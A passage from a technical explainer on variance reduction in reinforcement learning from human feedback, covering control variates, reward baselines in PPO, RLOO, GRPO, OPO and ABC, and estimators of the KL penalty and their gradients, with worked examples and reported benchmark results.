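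$$c^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,C)}{\operatorname{Var}C}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}X_{c^*} = (1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}X,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $C$. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%. Negative correlation works just as well, because $c^*$ is then negative. The coefficient has to be roughly right, however. At $2c^*$ the benefit is gone, and beyond that the correction adds noise.

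Suppose $X=U^2$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the control variate is $U$, which has mean $\tfrac12$. Then $c^*=1$ and $\rho^2=15/16$, so the variance falls from about 0.089 to 0.0056. The corrected estimate, $U^2-U+\tfrac12$, equals the average of $U^2$ and $(1-U)^2$, so the control variate gives the same answer as the antithetic pair with one calculation instead of two.

The covariance is rarely known in advance, so $c^*$ usually has to be estimated. Estimating it from the same samples it corrects makes the coefficient depend on the draws, which usually introduces a small bias. Using separate or earlier samples avoids this. The control variate formulas, like those for couplings, carry over to gradients.

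### Why a baseline does not bias the gradient

Write $S(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the score of a response. Without a baseline, a rollout contributes $R\,S$ to the policy gradient. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward turns this into $R\,S - b\,S$, so the score is the control variate and the baseline is its coefficient. The score has mean zero because probabilities always add up to 1:

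$$\mathbb{E}[b\,S] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof holds only if $b$ is independent of the sampled response. $b$ may depend on the prompt, on the current model, or on other responses drawn independently. If the program treats each token as a separate action, the baseline for a token may also depend on the tokens before it, because the same argument applies to the next-token distribution.

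*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013; first presented in 2001) describes an earlier analysis in which researchers warned that any baseline other than the average reward introduces a bias proportional to the difference. They had not noticed that the constant of proportionality is zero, so other baselines introduce no bias either.

The baseline does change the variance. For one prompt, with true gradient $\nabla J$,

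$$\mathbb{V}\big[(R-b)S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2, \qquad b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

The best baseline $b^*$ is the average reward weighted by the squared length of each response's score vector $S$. Any other baseline $b$ adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2$ to the variance. If rewards are uncorrelated with the squared length of the score, $b^*$ is the mean reward, which researchers call the value of the prompt, but otherwise the two differ, sometimes by a lot.

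### A two-armed bandit

A bandit problem consists of a single choice followed by a reward. The one-parameter model that answers correctly with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$ is a bandit with two choices, or arms, whose rewards are 1 and 0. In *ABC*, Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use this model to show that even the exact value can be a bad baseline.

The score is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. With baseline $b$, a correct answer contributes $(1-p)(1-b)$ to the gradient estimate and a wrong one contributes $pb$. These two numbers differ by $1-p-b$, so the variance is

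$$p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2.$$

With no baseline this is $p(1-p)^3$. With the exact value, $b=p$, it is $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$. With $b=1-p$ it is zero.

| Probability of the better arm | No baseline | Exact value, $b=p$ | Optimal, $b=1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.0064 | 0.0576 | 0 |

When a correct answer has probability $p=0.8$, using the exact expected reward, 0.8, as the baseline makes the variance nine times larger than with no baseline. The rare wrong answer causes this increase, because its score of −0.8 is four times as large in magnitude as the correct answer's 0.2. Without a baseline, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient estimate, while a correct one contributes 0.2, close to the true gradient of 0.16. Subtracting 0.8 from the reward changes the contributions to 0.04 for a correct answer and 0.64 for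 a wrong one. Subtracting 0.2 instead makes both contribute exactly 0.16. The expected-reward baseline gives a higher variance than no baseline whenever $p$ is above two thirds.

The perfect cancellation in the example doesn't carry over to language models. With two possible outcomes and one parameter, the reward-weighted score and the score are perfectly correlated, so $1-\rho^2$ is zero. A language model has a huge number of possible responses and a score vector with billions of entries, so no single number can cancel all the noise.

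Second, using no baseline does well at $p=0.8$ only because the reward for the wrong answer happens to be exactly 0. If the rewards were 11 and 10, the task would be the same, but the variance without a baseline would be about 16.6, which is 289 times the variance with the exact value as the baseline. Preference data cannot determine the zero point, because only reward differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model. A fitted reward model may therefore score all the responses to one prompt near 10 and all the responses to another near −3. A baseline that adapts to each prompt removes this arbitrary offset, which is probably most of its benefit in RLHF.

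### Baselines in use

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. Used purely as a baseline, the critic's prediction $V$ cannot bias the gradient, however wrong it is. But PPO usually lets predictions replace part of the reward as well. If $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward for that token, PPO weights the token's score by

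$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big).$$

Generalized advantage estimation weights each action's gradient term by an estimate of the advantage, the amount by which the action beats the policy's average from the same point. At $\lambda=1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the actual remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda=0$, it is the next reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. Smaller values of $\lambda$ usually give lower variance, but any value below 1 gives a biased gradient if the critic is wrong.

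ReMax replaces the critic with one extra response. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, it generates a greedy answer by taking the most probable token at every step, then uses that answer's reward as the baseline. The greedy answer depends only on the prompt and the model, so the gradient stays unbiased. However, its reward can be far from the best baseline. In the bandit at $p=0.8$, the greedy answer is correct and has a reward of 1, and using this as the baseline raises the variance to 0.102.

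REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws $k$ responses to each prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

The gradient estimate is also unbiased here, since the other responses are independent of response $i$. The baseline is noisy, which adds some variance. In the bandit at $p=0.8$, the variance per rollout is 0.109 with two responses and 0.065 with eight. As $k$ grows, it approaches 0.0576, the variance with the exact value as the baseline. Choi and colleagues found that concentrating rollouts on fewer prompts, as this method does, also raises the variance.

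Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all $G$ rewards in the group, including the response's own. That breaks the independence condition, but the damage is easy to calculate. The group mean is $\mu=\frac1G\big(R_i+(G-1)b_i\big)$, where $b_i$ is again the leave-one-out mean, so

$$R_i-\mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use this identity to show that using the group mean as the baseline gives the RLOO gradient multiplied by a constant. With eight responses, the expected gradient points in the right direction but is one eighth too short, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, it isn't shrunk, so it counts for slightly more than its stated weight $\beta$.

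None of these baselines tries to minimize variance. Computing $b^*$ requires the length of every response's gradient, which would normally take a separate backward pass through the network for each response. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, avoid this by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and have the same distribution of lengths. The squared length of the score is then proportional to the number of tokens $l_i$, and the optimal baseline becomes a length-weighted mean reward:

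$$b = \frac{\sum_i l_i R_i}{\sum_i l_i}.$$

The resulting method, OPO, includes each response's own reward in its baseline, as GRPO does. In GRPO the effect is a constant factor, but in OPO it depends on the response's length. If response $i$ has a share $w_i$ of all the tokens in its group, its advantage is multiplied by $1-w_i$, so a response with half the tokens loses half its advantage. This changes the direction of the expected gradient as well as its magnitude, though the effect fades as the group grows. Leaving each response out of its own baseline would remove the effect.

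| Baseline | Expected gradient | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction (PPO with $\lambda=1$) | Unbiased | Training a second network |
| Critic's prediction (PPO with $\lambda<1$) | Biased unless the critic is exact | Training a second network |
| Greedy answer's reward (ReMax) | Unbiased | One more response per prompt |
| Mean of the other responses (RLOO) | Unbiased | Several responses per prompt |
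| Group mean (GRPO without its division step) | $(G-1)/G$ of the true gradient | Several responses per prompt |
| Exact $b^*$ | Unbiased | Gradient length of every response |
| Length-weighted group mean (OPO) | Biased, less so in large groups | Several responses per prompt |

These entries apply to the first update on freshly sampled responses. PPO and GRPO often take several steps on the same batch and clip large changes in probability, which adds bias regardless of the baseline.

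The evidence for OPO's baseline is mixed. Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. OPO's average accuracy was 95.3% against GRPO's 95.1% on MATH-500, 68.5% against 68.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, and 50.0% against 50.2% on the 2025 one. The largest difference was in the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, 85.3% against 81.3%, but that is a gap of about one problem in 30. The GRPO runs also divided by the standard deviation and the OPO runs did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the baseline's effect.

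It is also unclear how well length predicts the size of the gradient. *VL Norm* found a roughly proportional relationship for a handful of questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that responses of the same length varied widely in squared score length, and that within a group the longer responses could even have the shorter scores. They did not measure full gradients, however. They used a proxy computed from the model's output probabilities,

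$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

which is close to 0 for a token the model was nearly certain to write. It is the exact squared gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, and extending it to all parameters takes a further assumption about how gradients spread through the network. Li and colleagues use it to give each token position its own baseline, an average of rewards weighted by the sum of $\hat w$ over all tokens so far.

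### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO has a second step. After subtracting the group mean, it divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_G$ of the group's rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_G}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts in the total update, because the standard deviation differs between prompts. If it were the same for every prompt, the division would only rescale the update. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the advantage as $c(R-b)$, where $c$ and $b$ depend on the prompt's success rate. The baseline $b$ affects only the variance, while the prompt weight $c$ changes the expected update.

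For rewards of 0 and 1 one can say exactly what the new objective is. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. A prompt that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 2, and one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time gets a weight of about 10. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

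The effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation depends on the size of the group. In a group of two with 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is $\tfrac12$ whenever the answers differ, so the division only doubles the update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that if a group of two instead has graded scores from a reward model, only the sign of $R_1-R_2$ survives, so a response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 10. The paper also finds that when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, the division can change where training settles.

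Groups in which all rewards are equal contribute nothing, with or without the division. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick calculate that the expected normalized update for such a prompt is 54% of its large-group value.

Papers disagree about how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards affects variance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the variance of the normalized gradient that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) holds that Dr. GRPO, a version that drops both this division and GRPO's averaging over response length, has lower bias but higher variance. Both can be right, because the two updates have different means and scales, so their variances are not directly comparable. Dividing one prompt's gradient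 by a fixed number scales its signal and noise equally, so the harm comes when that gradient is averaged with those of other prompts. If the responses to a prompt are all about equally good, the differences in their scores may be mostly reward model errors, and the division gives those errors as much weight in the average as real differences in quality on other prompts.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective deliberately. It averages the scores of the $K$ successful responses out of $N$, instead of dividing their sum by $N$. This moves the objective towards the average logarithm of the success rate, which emphasizes hard prompts. Because $K$ depends on every response, the usual proof for baselines doesn't apply, so the method subtracts the mean score of all $N$ responses, a control variate with mean zero and coefficient 1. The version used for training skips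 this subtraction when no response succeeds, which changes the expected update so that it follows the first $N-1$ terms of a series for the logarithm instead of the intended $N$.

### Does a pretrained model need low variance?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that destructive, high-variance updates are much less likely in RLHF than in classical reinforcement learning, so it isn't worth accepting bias to reduce the variance further. Classical reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy, which a few large, noisy updates can ruin. RLHF starts from a model that has been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Its vocabulary is large, but at each step nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens.

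They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with $\lambda$ and was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the unbiased setting with the highest variance. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. They then compared complete methods, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. The table gives the percentage of each method's responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response.

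| Method | Summarization | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

These results support the claim about bias more strongly than the broader idea that variance hardly matters. The experiment with $\lambda$ changed bias and variance together, so it shows that the bias hurt performance more than the lower variance helped. RLOO, which reduces variance without adding bias, was the best method in every column. It beat REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards by 3.5 to 9.7 points, but it also used more responses per prompt, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

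Later work suggests that variance is a bigger problem with longer responses. Ahmadian and colleagues trained their models with a context of 512 tokens. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and found that training could go well for hundreds of steps and then collapse, with a sudden surge in gradient size. They attribute this to variance, which grows with response length because every token's score is multiplied by the same final reward. Their models were also pretrained, though they had not been through supervised fine-tuning, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent the problem.

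A surge in the gradient could be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. The best evidence that it is a cause is that changing the baseline prevented collapse. With the token baseline, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 25.3% for GRPO, 24.4% for RLOO and 27.3% for OPO. These are each method's best scores during training, so if anything the comparison favors the runs that later collapsed. Groups of four also performed about as well as groups of 32, with roughly two thirds fewer generated tokens.

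The two sets of findings are compatible. One concerns short responses with learned preference rewards, and the other concerns long responses with rewards of 0 or 1 for a final answer. Variance reduction that does not change the expected gradient was useful in both settings.

### ABC and the return of the critic

One way to avoid the bias that critics introduce is to use the critic only as a control variate. Pan and colleagues do this with Advantage-Based Control Variates (ABC), published in September 2026. Their critic predicts the value $\hat V(s)$ of the text so far and the advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ of each possible next token $a$. They force the predicted advantages to average zero under the current policy.

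For a response with total reward $G$, the gradient contribution of the first token, $a_0$, is

$$\hat g = \Big(G - \hat V(s_0) - \sum_{t\ge0}\hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_0\mid s_0) + \sum_a \hat A(s_0,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_0).$$

The same formula applies to each later token, starting from its own position. The bracket contains the part of the reward that the critic did not predict. An ordinary baseline subtracts only $\hat V(s_0)$, but this estimator also subtracts the predicted effect of every token the model chose. Subtracting the later advantages causes no bias because each has mean zero given the text before it. Subtracting the first token's own advantage would by itself cause bias, so the last sum adds back exactly what that subtraction removes on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any critic whose advantages average zero, even if its predictions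 are inaccurate.

With a perfect critic and an environment that adds no randomness, the bracket is always zero. The remaining term is an exact average over the possible next tokens, so the model's choice of token adds no noise. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. In the two-armed bandit, the result is always $p(1-p)$, so ABC with an exact critic removes all the variance, while the exact value baseline makes it nine times larger.

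Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter critic. They measured the total gradient variance at the start of training, from 4,096 responses. A value baseline reduced it by about 30% compared with plain REINFORCE. Adding the advantages reduced it further for the smallest and largest models. It did not for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the critic made extreme errors on a few responses, because an unbiased control variate can still add noise when its predictions are bad.

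The next table shows average accuracy in percent after training, over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model size and method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, REINFORCE | 29.5 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 47.4 | 25.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6B, ABC | 53.2 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7B, REINFORCE | 62.3 | 36.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 67.1 | 39.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
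| 1.7B, ABC | 68.8 | 40.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 4B, REINFORCE | 75.5 | 52.3 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 4B, Dr. GRPO | 80.3 | 59.1 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| 4B, ABC | 78.5 | 59.1 | 13.1 | 10.9 |

ABC beat REINFORCE in all twelve comparisons. Against Dr. GRPO, it won seven, lost four and tied one. ABC took 100 gradient steps with 8,192 responses each, about 0.8 million responses in total, while Dr. GRPO took about 6,000 steps and 1.6 million responses. The difference in steps exaggerates the saving, since each ABC step used 32 times as many responses. The twofold saving in responses also leaves out the 8.2 million existing responses, from five models, on which Pan and colleagues first trained the critic. They acknowledge that they did not compare total compute. The method looks most attractive to developers who already have a large store of old responses.

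It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the advantages, because no training run used a value baseline alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also improved on REINFORCE by 6.5 points on MATH-500, although the advantages had not lowered its variance at the first step. On three of the four tests, the 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than either alternative when given 32 attempts at each, a weakness that the averages do not show.

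The most direct evidence on bias comes from a run that used the critic's advantages as the gradient weights, without correcting them by the actual reward. This biased version was ahead of ABC at first, so the critic had learned something useful, but the biased version then slowed while ABC kept improving. Low variance can evidently make up for bias early in training, when the gradient is large, but the bias remains later, when there is less left to gain.

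All these rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems, not from human preferences. ABC has not yet been tried on a reward model's graded scores, which may be easier or harder for a critic to predict than whether an answer is correct.

### When decisions share parameters

An exact critic minimizes the variance of each token's gradient contribution, but training uses the sum of those contributions. They can be correlated because the same parameters produce every token, so minimizing each variance separately does not necessarily minimize the variance of the sum. Pan and colleagues mention this limitation of their optimality proof. Zhao, Zhang and Wang derive an optimal correction in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-Box Feedback* (October 2026).

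Zhao and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no decisions, $b_1$ and $b_2$, each "yes" with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The reward is 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. At $p=\tfrac12$, the true gradient is $\tfrac14$ and plain REINFORCE has a variance of 12/64. A standard control variate built from the exact action-value function, which gives the expected reward after each possible choice, reduces this to 3/64. ABC with an exact critic would reduce it to 1/64, because it also removes the noise that the second decision adds to the first decision's term. They then add $\tfrac14$ to the action-value function for the first decision and $b_1/2$ to the one for the second. The resulting functions no longer give the true action values, but neither change introduces bias, and together they reduce the variance to zero because the errors in the two terms cancel.

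Zhao and colleagues find such corrections in general by going through the decisions in order and working out how much each choice shifts the expected value of the whole gradient estimate. These shifts add up to the total remaining error. Each has mean zero given the earlier choices, so they are uncorrelated and can be handled one at a time. Subtracting them all would remove the variance, but this would require already knowing the expected gradient. The practical version restricts each correction to the directions in which the network's weights can move at that decision, and calculates it by projection using a fitted model of the reward.

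The method was tested on choosing a portfolio of 12 assets, selecting software tools for an AI agent, and scheduling jobs on machines. The correction lowered the variance left by the action-value function and sped up learning in all three. The improvement was smallest in scheduling, where the reward is graded and therefore more informative. In tool selection, the fitted reward model became useful once its data contained roughly one expected success per task.

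These problems are much smaller than writing text. The tool-selection task involves four decisions with four options each, so it has only 256 possible outcomes, whereas a chatbot's response may contain thousands of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2018 study which found that action-dependent baselines brought little practical benefit over ordinary ones in reinforcement learning. They argue that the benefit depends on the structure of the problem, particularly on how strongly the decisions interact through shared parameters. Nobody has yet measured that interaction for a full-sized language model trained on human preferences.

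## Estimating the penalty for leaving the reference model

The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over every response the model could write, so training programs have to estimate it, usually from the same responses they sample for the policy gradient. Several estimators have the same mean but very different variances. Even though their means are equal, choosing the one with the lowest variance can change how the penalty affects the model.

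### Three estimators

Let $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled output divided by the trained model's. (The reward model's score keeps its subscript, $r_\phi$.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The KL divergence is by definition the mean of $k_1$ over the model's own outputs, so $k_1$ is unbiased. It is also noisy, and it is often negative although the divergence never is. $k_2$ is never negative but has a bias. $k_3$ adds $r-1$ to $k_1$, and the mean of $r-1$ under the model is zero:

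$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r-1] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} - 1 = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) - 1 = 0.$$

So $k_3$ is $k_1$ plus a control variate, and it is also unbiased. When the two models nearly agree, $r$ is close to 1 and $-\log r$ is close to $-(r-1)$, so the added term cancels most of the noise. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. When their means were 0.1 apart, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true divergence, and that of $k_3$ was 1.42 times. When the means were 1 apart, these ratios were 2 and 1.7, so $k_3$ had lost most of its advantage. The bias of $k_2$ rose from 0.2% to 25% of the true divergence.

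An example with a three-word vocabulary shows how the advantage can reverse. Suppose the reference model gives words A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The table compares a trained model that has moved a little with one that has almost stopped using word C.

| Trained model (A, B, C) | Estimator | Value at A | Value at B | Value at C | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | $k_1$ | 0.223 | −0.288 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
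| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | $k_3$ | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| 0.6, 0.399, 0.001 | $k_1$ | 0.405 | −0.003 | −5.3 | 0.237 | 0.071 |
| 0.6, 0.399, 0.001 | $k_3$ | 0.072 | 0.000 | 193.7 | 0.237 | 37.5 |

For the model that has moved a little, $k_3$ has about 190 times less variance than $k_1$. For the other model, it has about 530 times more, because word C has $r=200$. Although $k_3$ is unbiased, a sample of 100 draws will miss word C about nine times out of ten, and the average of $k_3$ will then be near 0.04, less than a fifth of the true value.

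The trouble lies in the coefficient. Schulman set it to 1 because $\log r \le r-1$, which guarantees that $k_3$ is never negative, and noted that the variance-minimizing value is hard to calculate. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that the covariance between $k_1$ and $r-1$ is minus the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The best coefficient is therefore

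$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)},$$

which is 0.96 for the model that has moved a little and 0.03 for the one that has abandoned word C.

### Averaging exactly over the next word

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but $k_1$ uses only the probability of the token it happened to pick. Amini and colleagues use the rest. Their Rao-Blackwellized estimator keeps the sampled response as context and, at each position, replaces the sampled log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary:

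$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The estimate is unbiased and never negative. The extra sums take little compute compared with running the network, but the program must store both models' full next-token distributions instead of one number per token.

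At any single position, the exact average cannot have a higher variance than the sampled value. Amini and colleagues state that this also holds for a whole response, but their proof ignores correlations between positions, and a two-word example contradicts the claim. Suppose the model writes "a c" or "b c" with equal probability. The reference model starts with "a" 80% of the time and follows it with "c" 25% of the time. It starts with "b" the other 20% of the time and always follows it with "c". It therefore gives each response a probability of 0.2, so $k_1$ is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ for both and has no variance. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate has the same mean, but it is 1.61 after "a" and 0.22 after "b". It varies because exact averaging removes the error at the first position, which in $k_1$ cancels the error at the second.

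Such cancellation is probably uncommon in real text, and the new estimator did better in tests. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews, trained it with DPO to write positive ones, and estimated its divergence from the original on 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimate averaged over prompts.

| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
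|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| $k_1$ with the best coefficient on $r-1$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| $k_3$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Exact averaging roughly halved the variance. The control variate hardly reduced it even with the best coefficient, and a coefficient of 1 greatly increased it on some prompts, mostly because of negative reviews that had high probability under the original model but that the trained model almost never wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of $k_3$ to numerical instability, but samples that miss the rarest responses would produce the same shortfall. The test also puts $k_3$ at a disadvantage because it uses the ratio for a whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. RLHF programs usually compute $k_3$ for each token and sum the results, which keeps the ratios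 less extreme.

They then used RLOO to train the film-review model against a sentiment classifier, estimating the gradient of the penalty either in the plain way or with exact averages (the Rao-Blackwellized version). Over five runs each, the plain version varied widely in both reward and divergence, while the Rao-Blackwellized version reached a high reward at a moderate divergence every time. They also trained 18 models with each method, at penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.1, and identified those on the reward-KL frontier, meaning that no other model beat them on both counts. Rao-Blackwellized training produced 76% of the models on the frontier, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5. Both results were statistically significant, but they come from one small model and one easy task. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*,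 says the method is not yet standard practice, and suggests this may be because summing over the vocabulary takes more computation and existing baselines are adequate.

### A good value can have a bad gradient

Schulman's post is about estimating a number, for instance to monitor how far a model has moved. Training needs the gradient of that number. Let $k$ be any unbiased estimator of the divergence, and let $S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the score of the response. The parameters affect the mean of $k$ in two ways, by changing the value of $k$ for each response and by changing which responses the model writes. The product rule gives one term for each:

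$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,k(y) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,S].$$

Programs usually compute only one of these terms. The older practice in RLHF is to subtract $\beta k$ from the reward, which treats $k$ as a fixed number and multiplies it by the score, giving $\mathbb{E}[k\,S]$. GRPO instead adds $\beta k$ to the loss, so automatic differentiation gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$ and omits the effect on sampling. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator.

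For $k_1$, the derivative $\nabla_\theta k_1$ is $S$, which has mean zero. Placing $k_1$ in the reward therefore gives an unbiased gradient, whereas placing it in the loss adds noise but, on average, no penalty.

For $k_3$, differentiating $r$ gives $-rS$, so $\nabla_\theta k_3 = (1-r)S$. Placed in the loss, it has the expected gradient

$$\mathbb{E}[(1-r)S] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

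This is the gradient of a KL divergence with the two models swapped, often called the forward KL. Placed in the reward, $k_3$ supplies the other term, which must be the correct gradient minus this one:

$$\mathbb{E}[k_3 S] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

Near the reference model, the two divergences are almost equal, so their gradients nearly cancel and the penalty has almost no effect. Further away, the penalty can push the fine-tuned model in the wrong direction.

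The biased estimator $k_2$ has the right gradient when used in the loss, because $\nabla_\theta k_2 = -\log r\,S = k_1 S$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives all three results for the loss. The next table applies the formulas to the model that has almost stopped using word C. The last column is the expected gradient of the penalty with respect to the word's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. A negative number means that training makes the word more likely.

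| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Word C |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | −0.0055 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | Correct | −0.0055 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward KL | −0.199 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Correct minus forward KL | +0.193 |

Using $k_3$ in the loss raises word C's probability 36 times as strongly as intended, while using it in the reward pushes that probability toward zero. The reward case goes wrong when the model samples word C. There $k_1$ is −5.3, which acts as a bonus for using a word the model has come to use less than the reference model does, but $k_3$ is 193.7, which acts as a huge penalty.

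Tang and Munos point out that when $k_3$ is used in the loss, the penalty's expected gradient comes entirely from the control variate $r-1$, a mean-zero term included only to reduce variance. If this term has coefficient $\lambda$, then $-\log r + \lambda(r-1)$ estimates the same divergence for every $\lambda$, but its expected gradient in the loss is $\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$.

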